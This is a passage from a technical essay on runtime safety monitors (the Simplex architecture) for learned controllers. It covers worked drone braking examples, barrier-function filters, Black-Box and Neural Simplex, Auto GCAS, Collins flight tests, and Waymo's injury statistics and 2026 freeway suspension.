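The set depends on the backup as well as the machine. Weaker brakes shrink it, and a backup that can also steer around the wall enlarges it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, although finding both is much of the work.

### Why the machine stays safe

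At each sensor reading, the monitor computes every state the machine could reach before the monitor's next decision can take effect, whatever the learned controller commands in the meantime. If all those states are in the recoverable set $R$, the monitor may give control to the learned controller. Otherwise, it gives control to the backup.

Suppose the machine starts in $R$ with the backup in control. The monitor lets the learned controller act only after checking that every state the machine could reach before the next decision takes effect is in $R$. If a check fails, the backup takes over while the machine is still in $R$, and from there it can keep the machine safe. So the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

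This argument does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. It holds for a badly trained network, for one that developers retrained yesterday, and even for one that adapts in flight. But it makes many assumptions about everything else:

1. The machine starts in $R$.
2. From every state in $R$, the backup keeps the real machine safe for as long as necessary.
3. The monitor's model covers everything the machine could do before the next decision, including the strongest command its motors can carry out and the strongest disturbance.
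4. The sensors report the true state, or their error has a known limit that the monitor allows for.
5. The monitor and backup always finish their calculations on time.
6. The learned controller cannot corrupt or block the monitor, the backup or the switch between them.
7. The monitor, the backup and the switch have no serious bugs.
8. The motors and control surfaces obey the backup.
9. The definition of an unsafe state includes every harm that matters.

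In the inequality from the first section, $r$ is the probability that the safeguard fails once something has gone wrong. If all nine assumptions hold, $r$ is zero, so $r$ is at most the probability that at least one of them fails during an emergency.

Good software engineering helps most with the assumptions about timing, isolation and bugs. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network that controlled a pendulum under Linux and put the monitor and backup in a separate partition of the same chip. Only that partition had access to the pendulum's sensors and motor. The monitor also treated a late command from the neural network as a fault, which mattered because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

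The starting condition can also fail, for instance when a gust blows a drone out of $R$. UCSD PL's *Model meets reality* (2015) therefore proposes a stronger requirement for a quadcopter's monitor, that a quadcopter starting just outside the safe region should stay close to it and eventually return.

### A drone approaching a wall

A drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s. The monitor needs 0.2 seconds to act, including the wait for the next sensor reading. During that time the learned controller may accelerate towards the wall at 5 m/s², the most the motors can deliver. The backup then brakes at 5 m/s².

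In the 0.2 seconds of delay, the drone covers

$$10 \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 0.2^2 = 2.1 \text{ m}$$

and speeds up to 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes $11^2/(2 \times 5) = 12.1$ metres. The monitor must therefore switch when the wall is still 14.2 metres away. A designer who forgot the delay would calculate 10 metres, and the drone could hit the wall at 6.5 m/s.

If the real drone brakes at only 4 m/s², because its battery is low or the simulator overestimated its braking, it needs 15.1 metres to stop and the monitor must switch control 17.2 metres from the wall. A monitor set to 14.2 metres would still switch as designed, but the drone could hit the wall at 4.9 m/s, because the monitor's braking assumption is also subject to the sim-to-real gap.

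| Difference from the design | Distance reading at which the monitor must switch | Worst impact speed if it switches at a reading of 14.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 m | none |
| Braking is 4 m/s² | 17.2 m | 4.9 m/s |
| Delay is 0.3 s | 16.5 m | 4.7 m/s |
| Sensor reads 1 m too far | 15.2 m | 3.2 m/s |
| All three | 20.8 m | 7.2 m/s |

The gap between simulation and reality is easier to deal with in the monitor than in the learned controller, because it affects a few numbers that engineers can measure. They can fly the backup's braking manoeuvre 300 times on the real drone. If braking never falls below 4 m/s², the $3/n$ rule limits the chance of weaker braking to about 1 percent, provided the tests include low batteries, tailwinds and worn propellers. The designer can then set the monitor to assume braking of 4 m/s², but the drone has to fly more slowly. At 14.2 metres from the wall,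 the learned controller may fly at only 8.9 m/s instead of 10.

Measurements made before a flight don't help if the drone is damaged during it. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second monitor that estimates how far the drone's motion departs from the model and switches to the backup controller when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The backup is designed to tolerate changes in the drone's dynamics, and one version uses L1 adaptive control. The designer still has to know in advance how large those changes can be. Wang and colleagues also assume that no sensor or actuator fails.

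### Making the recoverable set larger

Engineers who cannot calculate $R$ exactly use a smaller set that they can show to be recoverable. This is safe, but the monitor then interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary.

Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov calculation to fit an ellipsoid of recoverable states for their pendulum. An index measured how close the state was to the ellipsoid's edge, from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge. The backup controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. The network had trained only in simulation. When someone pushed the real pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability until the backup took over and recovered it.

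Their monitor checked only the current state and did not predict the next one, to save computing time. They acknowledge that the stability guarantee requires this prediction, but they omitted it because the ellipsoid was conservative and the pendulum never left the truly recoverable region in their experiments. They also simulated the backup from points along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's constants by 5 percent, and found no unrecoverable states. This is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but a certifier would have to treat it as a test result instead of a proof.

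Some of the caution comes from calculating everything in advance, for every situation at once. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* adds a reachability calculation that runs during operation and covers only the current situation. It reports a usable region 227 percent larger for a simulated pendulum. Maderbacher and colleagues also enlarge $R$ during operation. When the learned controller would leave $R$, the backup takes over, and the software tries to prove that the forbidden state was recoverable. If it succeeds, it adds the state to $R$ and does not interrupt the controller there again. Otherwise, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into $R$.

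Another approach is to have several backups and use whichever suits the situation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do this for a wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They do the computationally demanding work beforehand and assemble the relevant safe region during operation. Assembling it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. They also used a detailed simulator, which included dynamics missing from their equations, to find out how far ahead the monitor had to predict.

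A team without good equations could estimate $R$ from data by starting the backup in many states and recording which ones it recovers from. A second neural network can learn the boundary of $R$ from these results, though Nesti and colleagues advise certifying that network before a monitor relies on it. If the backup recovers from all 459 states in a random sample from the region, the team can be 99 percent confident that it fails from at most 1 percent of the states there.

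That figure holds for states drawn at random, but the learned controller determines where handovers occur. If it tends to approach the boundary where the backup fails, nearly every handover could end in an accident. The team could test the backup from states where handovers actually happen, but would then have to repeat the tests whenever the learned controller changed. The data-based region therefore lacks one of the main advantages of the proof, which holds for any learned controller.

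### Filters that adjust the command

A switch replaces the learned controller's command completely, even if a small correction would be enough. A command filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. It usually relies on a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

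where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin $h$ can then shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero.

For the drone, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after full braking. If $u$ is the acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $b = 5$, $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter has no effect at 30 metres from the wall. At 20 metres it forbids any acceleration. At 15 metres it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it requires full braking at 5 m/s². As long as $h$ is not negative, the filter never requires more than full braking, so a permitted command always exists.

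The filter does not need a separate backup controller, but the designer must still show that some safe command is always available. This was easy to show for one drone and one wall. With several obstacles and limited motors, the constraints may conflict. Jäger and colleagues warn that the optimization may then have no solution, or may not finish in time. They also warn that finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is still an open problem.

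Sources disagree about whether filters make control smoother. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because their commands change gradually, while a simple switch can alternate rapidly between two controllers and wear out the actuators. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can also alternate rapidly, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off. In the drone example, the limit changes smoothly with distance, but noisy readings would make it jump.

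Barrier functions also work with an ordinary switch. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier function to prove that the backup controller is safe, then automatically derives the switching rule from the same function.

Blending the two controllers' commands makes the system hard to verify. For example, if the learned controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal mixture of their commands would send the aircraft straight into it.

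### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup controller. At each step, the backup produces a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's command and brings the machine to a safe state, such as a standstill. A verified checker simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe throughout, the checker stores it and the machine carries out its first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

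The proof is again by induction. The machine starts with a safe sequence of commands, and the checker replaces it only with another safe sequence, so the machine always has one to follow. It stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, because it follows only commands that have passed the check.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a system intended mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet, while adding the checker, which required 1,500 feet of separation, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The checker let them come as close as 1,600 feet, so it disturbed their planned routes much less. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely,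 with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet.

This approach depends more on the model, because the checker has to predict an entire manoeuvre. The commands in a stored sequence are also fixed, so they do not correct for a gust, and the range of possible positions widens with every step. Mehmood and colleagues could bound this range in about two milliseconds for seven simple robots, but for the aircraft they used a single simulation of each sequence, with no allowance for disturbances.

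The simulation may also be too slow. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could therefore simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead, which is probably too short for a whole avoidance manoeuvre. Running out of time would not be dangerous, but the aircraft would keep following old commands instead of their planned routes.

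### Neural Simplex

In early versions of Simplex, the backup kept control until someone re-enabled the unverified controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that returns control automatically and uses the interruption to retrain the neural network controller.

The simulated rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, a threshold that includes a safety distance. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so the two controllers do not alternate rapidly.

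While the backup drives, the network continues to propose commands. The software simulates each one for a single step and gives the network a large penalty if the command would have made the rover unrecoverable. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor in 1,000 runs. It issued an unrecoverable command in 100 of them before retraining and in 8 afterwards. It also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to that course.

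A monitor can prevent a network from learning to avoid its own mistakes during training. In a pendulum experiment, the monitor replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the backup controller, and the network trained on the replacement. The resulting networks issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties for their own unrecoverable commands issued none.

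A developer who trains a controller with the monitor active may produce one that depends on the monitor. Such a controller causes more emergencies, so the monitor has to be correspondingly more reliable to keep the accident rate the same. If the controller is retrained in service, the safety proof still holds, but earlier measurements of the controller's failure rate no longer apply.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

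Some monitors check the network's inputs instead of the machine's position and speed. A simple version records the average and spread of the training inputs and raises an alarm when a new input is far from them. Others compare several trained networks and raise an alarm when their outputs disagree. Nesti and colleagues mention such methods as possible additions to their monitor but did not use them.

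These monitors give weaker assurance because the familiarity of an input doesn't determine whether the controller will act safely. An input monitor would raise an alarm if a drone saw wallpaper that was not in its training images, even if the drone was flying well. It would raise no alarm if the drone flew down an ordinary corridor, with every image typical of its training, and accelerated into the end wall because it had learned to exploit a simulator error. The F-15's uncertainty monitor had a similar weakness.

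The safety proof cannot be adapted to fix this. It works because the equations of motion determine which positions and speeds can lead to a collision, and no comparable law relates how unusual an image is to the chance of an accident. An alarm is also useful only if the machine can still recover when the alarm goes off, and a physical monitor has to establish that anyway.

Thresholds are hard to set as well. A camera that takes 50 images a second produces 180,000 an hour. If the monitor rejects the strangest 1 percent of normal images, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To keep false alarms to one an hour, it can reject only one normal image in 180,000. Confirming a rate that low takes over half a million images by the $3/n$ rule, and more if consecutive images are nearly identical, as they usually are. For a policy trained in simulation, those images must come from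 the real camera, because a monitor calibrated on simulated images may reject normal real ones.

Input monitors are still useful for detecting conditions that a physical monitor does not measure. Fog does not change a drone's position or speed, but it can take the drone outside its operating domain, and an input monitor may detect the fog before the drone does anything dangerous. The input monitor can then request a cautious action, such as slowing down, while the physical monitor remains responsible for preventing collisions.

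### False alarms and missed switches

A wider margin makes the monitor less likely to switch to the backup too late, but more likely to stop a drone that was about to turn away by itself. Suppose the drone's distance sensor has random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the monitor switches 1 metre early to allow for these errors, it will still switch too late in 2.3 percent of worst-case approaches. With a margin of 1.5 metres this falls to 0.13 percent, and with 2.5 metres to about three in ten million.

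The right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm, with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

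To find a threshold that pilots would accept, researchers had them dive towards the ground and start recovering when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

False alarms can reduce safety by making people distrust the monitor. Suppose a machine has a real emergency once in 10,000 hours and a false alarm once in 100 hours. Operators will see 100 false alarms for each real emergency. If they switch the monitor off 1 percent of the time in response, and emergencies are equally likely at any time, then $r$ is at least 1 percent. The example in the first section, by contrast, needed a safeguard that misses only one emergency in 200,000.

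A larger recoverable set reduces false alarms without making the monitor switch too late, which is why many researchers try to enlarge it. Better sensors and faster monitors have the same benefit.

### Failures that affect both the controller and the monitor

Assuming that sensor errors follow a bell curve is optimistic. A depth camera may report the distance to whatever is behind a glass wall instead of the distance to the glass, an error of many metres that no reasonable margin covers. If the learned controller and the monitor use the same camera, the drone flies into the glass even though both work as designed.

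The most serious weakness of Simplex for learned controllers is that the monitor and the controller can share sensors, because most of the diagnosed failures in the physical trials began in the sensors, the wiring or the position estimate. The saturated accelerometer that misled the Delft racing drone would also have misled a monitor using the same position estimate. If one emergency in 100 starts with a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting the danger, $r$ is at least 1 percent, however carefully engineers have verified the monitor's code.

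A protective system with a bad sensor can also cause an accident. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2026) use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as an example. A faulty sensor could indicate that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS would then push it down. The pilots trimmed it back up, but MCAS could activate again. A monitor that takes control because of one faulty reading could fail in the same way, although MCAS was not a Simplex monitor and involved no learned controller.

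Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different kind, because sonar detects glass that a camera misses. They can also check the readings, and Hobbs and colleagues describe tests for missing signals and implausible values. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents it from rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling towards the ground, but the pilot has no protection until the fault clears.

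Redundant computers help with hardware faults. In the three-computer version of Simplex by Sha and colleagues, one computer controls the machine while the others monitor its behaviour and can vote to replace it. This works even if one computer runs malicious software. *GURU* (2026) describes differently designed software as the established defence in nuclear plants against bugs that every copy shares. Different designs make shared failures less likely, but Butler and Finelli's doubts about demonstrating that the designs fail independently still apply.

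The training simulator is a less obvious shared component. Suppose the simulated drone brakes at 5 m/s², but the real one brakes at only 4. Training may produce a policy that flies as fast as the simulated braking allows. If engineers calculate the recoverable set with the same simulator, the monitor will permit that speed, even though the real drone can't stop in time. Engineers can largely avoid this by taking the monitor's numbers from physical tests of the backup.

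### Tasks with no safe backup

Simplex works only if the vehicle has a safe state to fall back on. A car can often stop, and a drone can hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers use circling as its safe state. For spacecraft, they use orbits that stay clear of other objects. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, so the backup mostly gives a person or another system time to act.

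An insulin pump has an even weaker backup. Phan and colleagues note that a controller cannot take back an excessive dose and can only switch the pump off. Their monitor therefore has to predict, before each dose, whether the patient's blood glucose would fall too low with the pump off afterwards. In their simulations, retraining reduced the runs with an unrecoverable dose from all 1,000 to none. But their definition of a recoverable state covers only low glucose, and leaving the pump off eventually makes glucose too high.

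In some tasks the recoverable set is temporarily empty. A two-legged robot in mid-stride may fall if it stops, and an aircraft close to touchdown may be too low and slow to climb away. Designers can sometimes add a better backup, such as one that completes the step before standing still. They can also have the monitor check conditions earlier, so that the machine begins the risky phase only if they are good. Once that phase has begun, the monitor cannot protect the machine from a bad command. During that period $r$ is 1, and the learned controller must meet the whole safety requirement by itself.

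## The service record of monitored aircraft and driverless cars

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, has protected F-16 pilots for more than a decade. Its record is evidence about runtime monitors but not about learned controllers, because it monitors a human pilot. Engineers have let monitored neural networks fly or drive vehicles only in small demonstrations. Driverless cars have produced far more service data, and Waymo has the largest record.

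### An automatic pull-up for fighter jets

Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, produced for NASA, lists the steps a ground collision avoidance system repeats throughout a flight. The computer predicts the aircraft's possible escape paths, predicts the threat, and determines whether the aircraft needs to evade. If so, it flies the escape and notifies the pilot. For Auto GCAS, the threat is the ground, which the system locates using a stored terrain map, and the escape is to roll upright and pull up. The recoverable set therefore contains every state from which that manoeuvre still clears the terrain.

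Suppose an F-16 is upside down in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g, it loses 125 metres in the roll and about 210 in the pull-up, so the recovery has to begin at least 335 metres above the ground. To avoid nuisance activations, the designers allow the recovery to begin at most 1.5 seconds before that point, which means below about 520 metres. The combined errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted roll and pull-up must fit within the 190 metres between those heights. Auto GCAS can keep nuisance activations rare only because engineers know the F-16's motion and the terrain that accurately.

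The system starts a recovery without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright. At that time it had saved four pilots. The latest published count, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019.

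Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious and less certain when the pilot was conscious, although the system acts so late that a conscious pilot would have had very little time left.

According to AFRL, three-quarters of F-16 fatalities occur when a controllable aircraft flies into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these, or about 74 percent of all F-16 fatalities. The 11 saves are too few to establish the 98 percent figure. Even if the system had never missed, 11 successes in 11 emergencies would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 24 percent, and confirming 98 percent would take 149 successes in a row. The figure must therefore rest mainly on analysis of what the system would do in such accidents.

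Measuring a miss rate would also require a count of the crashes that Auto GCAS should have prevented but didn't. One known gap is that the system is designed not to start a recovery when something it depends on has failed. Other gaps emerged after installation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots were still checking fixes for problems found in the field.

Civil aviation has a much shorter record with a comparable function. Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft without the pilot, first activated in service on 20 December 2025 (AIN, 2026). A King Air lost cabin pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged in response to the low pressure. The pilots were still conscious but chose to leave it on, and the aircraft landed safely in Colorado. In a sense this was a false alarm, because low cabin pressure is only an indirect sign that pilots cannot fly.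 Such false alarms are tolerable when the backup can complete the flight.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most monitors for learned controllers will have, because terrain doesn't move and the same manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

### A learned planner under a monitor in flight

Boeing trained a neural network to plan routes around other moving aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a simulator that reduced the problem to two aircraft on a flat map, 20 kilometres on each side. Training took 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated time.

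To allow for the sim-to-real gap, the team made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one, a Cessna Caravan. The simulated aircraft could turn at only 3 degrees per second, while the Caravan could manage 5, so a route flown in simulation should be within the Caravan's abilities. Sending the network's commands straight to the aircraft's controls still didn't work reliably, because the mismatch in dynamics caused oscillations. Instead, the software ran the network inside its own simulator, recorded the resulting path as 20 waypoints covering 400 seconds, and gave those to the existing autopilot, which could correct for the mismatch. Planning a route this way took less than 60 milliseconds.

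In more than 10,000 random simulated conflicts, the planner avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. Most failures began with the two aircraft too close together. The tests assumed a single intruder that never changed course and whose position the planner knew perfectly. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the planner fails too often to work without a monitor.

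Collins Aerospace supplied the monitor. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) includes a diagram of the flight demonstration that shows two real aircraft, one acting as the intruder. The neural planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The monitor predicted the aircraft's path under each route and the intruder's path, assessed the separation and selected a plan. The team flew encounters from various directions, including one with a moving area of bad weather, and also flew with a network it had deliberately made defective.

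The test with the defective network is the most useful of these for certification. A good network might run for a long time before anything goes wrong, but a defective one creates emergencies on demand, so testers can measure $r$, the safeguard's miss probability, directly. Supporting the first section's figure of one miss in 200,000 emergencies would still take about 600,000 staged emergencies without a miss, which only a simulator could supply. Cofer doesn't report how many encounters were flown, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it does.

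Staged defects also have to resemble real ones. A broken network tests whether the monitor rejects bad plans, but not what happens when the intruder's broadcast position is wrong, which could mislead both planners and the monitor at once.

The flights also failed to reveal some faults in the undamaged network. Engineers used the Marabou solver to check one of the project's networks, which had two layers of 64 neurons, in six kinds of encounter. It behaved as expected in only one. When the two aircraft flew side by side in the same direction and dangerously close, it always turned away. Cofer describes a case in which the network failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance, probably because the aircraft rarely got that close in training. An emergency planner can therefore be least reliable in the emergencies that matter most, even when its average score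 is high.

Collins had earlier tried the same approach on the ground, with a network that steered a taxiing aircraft. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the network. Collins used several different monitors and generated some of the critical components automatically from formal specifications, which addresses the assumption that the monitor has no serious bugs.

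### A rover with an isolated backup

Nesti and colleagues tested their pendulum's backup with a push, and gave a second machine, a four-wheeled rover, harder tests. The rover's network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and learned in simulation to drive along randomly generated corridors. It then drove the real rover, without further training, along a 20-metre course with a right and a left turn.

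As with the pendulum, the monitor and backup ran in an isolated part of the computer, the only part that could command the motors. Only the part running the network had internet access. The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance ahead and to each side. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

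The team tested the forward distance limits by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. They had set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. The last test simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had not been trained at that speed, but the backup kept slowing it near the walls and it completed the course.

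The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious side limits would have stopped the rover constantly, so the team made them smaller. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network can never command more than 1 m/s. Relying on that assumption weakens the safety argument, because a Simplex monitor is supposed to work whatever the untrusted controller does, and the simulated attack broke the assumption. The rover hit nothing in the published run, but its side limits have not had the same full-speed test as the front ones.

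The network and the monitor also relied on the same laser scanner, and Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a check for sensor faults. They recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they do not give the total number of runs, so their results, like those of the Collins flights, are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support a comparison with human drivers. In an analysis reported by Fortune in November 2026, the company compared the more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026 with similar human driving. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury.

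Waymo trains its software on recorded driving as well as in simulation, and it surrounds the learned parts with other safeguards, so its cars are not a pure example of a policy trained in simulation. Their record covers the whole system, which a certificate would also have to cover.

Waymo can count its own crashes because its cars record them, but it has to estimate the crash rate of human drivers. It starts from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the areas it serves. It then restricts the figures to similar vehicles and roads, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes.

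Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and a fleet with 82 percent fewer would have about 194. With that many crashes, random variation is small, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 85 percent for the reduction, and errors in the human baseline matter more.

| Change to the human baseline | Reduction in injury crashes |
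|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported crashes, if police miss a third | 73% |
| Comparison with drivers who crash half as often as average | 64% |
| Both changes | 46% |

The allowance for unreported crashes can be criticized because nobody can observe them, and an overestimate makes driverless cars look too safe compared with human drivers. Leaving the allowance out would make driverless cars look worse than they should, since a robotaxi company has to report minor injuries that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

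Which human drivers to compare against is partly a question of policy. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right comparison for judging whether replacing human driving reduces injuries. A certifier might reasonably require a machine to match a sober, attentive driver in a new car, and the margin would then be smaller.

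The human baseline also has to cover the same driving conditions as the fleet. If a company suspends its service in storms, a human crash rate that includes storms is too high for a fair comparison. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that moves onto freeways will appear to improve unless the baseline changes too.

The estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to remove the advantage altogether, and none of these objections suggests an error close to that size. Waymo's own analysts did the calculation, so an independent one would be useful, but the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer ordinary injury crashes.

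### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Separately, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV considered the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because closures contain workers and equipment.

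According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and the company had taken corrective steps. The DMV will lift the new restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

The order covers the permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other freeway markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists continued, according to EconoTimes'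 *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In the first section's terms, the DMV and Waymo reduced the operating domain and kept the part with better evidence.

The suspension is consistent with the injury record. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to the count of injury crashes. Even if some had caused injuries, the average would hardly have changed. For example, if one mile in 10,000 ran past an active freeway closure, and the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers on those miles, the overall reduction would fall from 82 percent to 81.9 percent.

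An average over quiet city streets, however, does not measure the risk to a road worker inside the closure. A service record can support a claim about a particular condition only if the fleet has operated in that condition often enough and someone has counted those results separately.

The closure on Route 101 also shows how a mistake can recur across a fleet. Three human drivers who reach the same closure may make different decisions, but three cars with the same software are likely to make the same one, so a fleet's failures are less independent than the $3/n$ rule assumes. An advantage of shared software is that a working correction reaches every car.

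Recalls are the formal version of such corrections. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to notify the US road safety regulator and fix it, usually with an update if the fault is in the software. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and at the end of the month one of them still had no fix. A recall is evidence that the company and the regulator find defects in service, but also that the defect got through every test before release.

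### Simulation and the next release

Waymo approves its own software releases, using a process that it has described publicly since 2020 and that relies heavily on simulation. Engineers run a candidate version through simulations of reconstructed crashes, staged conflicts and large amounts of ordinary traffic. In the conflict tests, they compare it with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average driver in the injury record. They also test on closed tracks and public roads, and an internal safety board considers all the results together.

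Developers need simulation because they can't wait for each new version to meet rare conflicts on the road. Simulations reconstructed from a car's own logs did well on everyday measures in trials by Luo and colleagues. Construction closures are harder to simulate, because the simulator needs realistic cones, signs, workers and police, in arrangements that the developers have to think of. Waymo had good reason to test closures thoroughly after the incidents in May, but its cars still entered one in the autumn. The first correction worked less well on the road than in whatever tests supported it.

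The 270 million miles come from many versions of the software, so they are strong evidence about Waymo's development process but weaker evidence about any one release. Suppose the current version has 0.72 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82 percent below the assumed human rate of four, and an update doubles this. In its first 10 million miles, the new version would have about 14 injury crashes instead of seven. An alarm set to go off at 13 injury crashes would catch the change about two-thirds of the time and would go off needlessly for about 3 percent of good updates. Waymo would cover those 10 million miles in four weeks at half a million rides a week and five miles a ride. The worse version would still be 64 percent below the human rate, so the company has to compare each version with the previous one, not just with human drivers, to detect the change.

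Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage provides less evidence about them. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Even if no one had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, 270 million miles would only have ruled out a fatal accident rate above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is a tenth of that would take around 2.7 billion miles.

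Driverless cars are even further from meeting aviation's standard. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours of driving. A kind of failure that never occurred in that time could still have a probability of one in 4.5 million per hour. That is below aviation's limit for a major failure, but not quite low enough for a hazardous one, and more than 200 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

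## What aviation regulators accept so far

Even Waymo's record is too short to show compliance with aviation's stricter limits. Aviation regulators have started with neural networks whose failure would do little harm. The best-documented American example is a network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its suggestions. The FAA is working through individual projects like this one and plans to base general guidance on them, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first. Neither agency has settled how to approve a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

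### Europe's learning assurance

In conventional development assurance, applicants look for errors in requirements and code. EASA wants them to also check the data and the training, and calls this learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the applicant must also show that the network generalizes, meaning it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. In the added V, developers choose the data, train the network and check it on data not used in training. They then build the network into the aircraft's computer and verify it again to show that its behaviour has not degraded. They also keep records linking each version of the network to the data and training runs that produced it.

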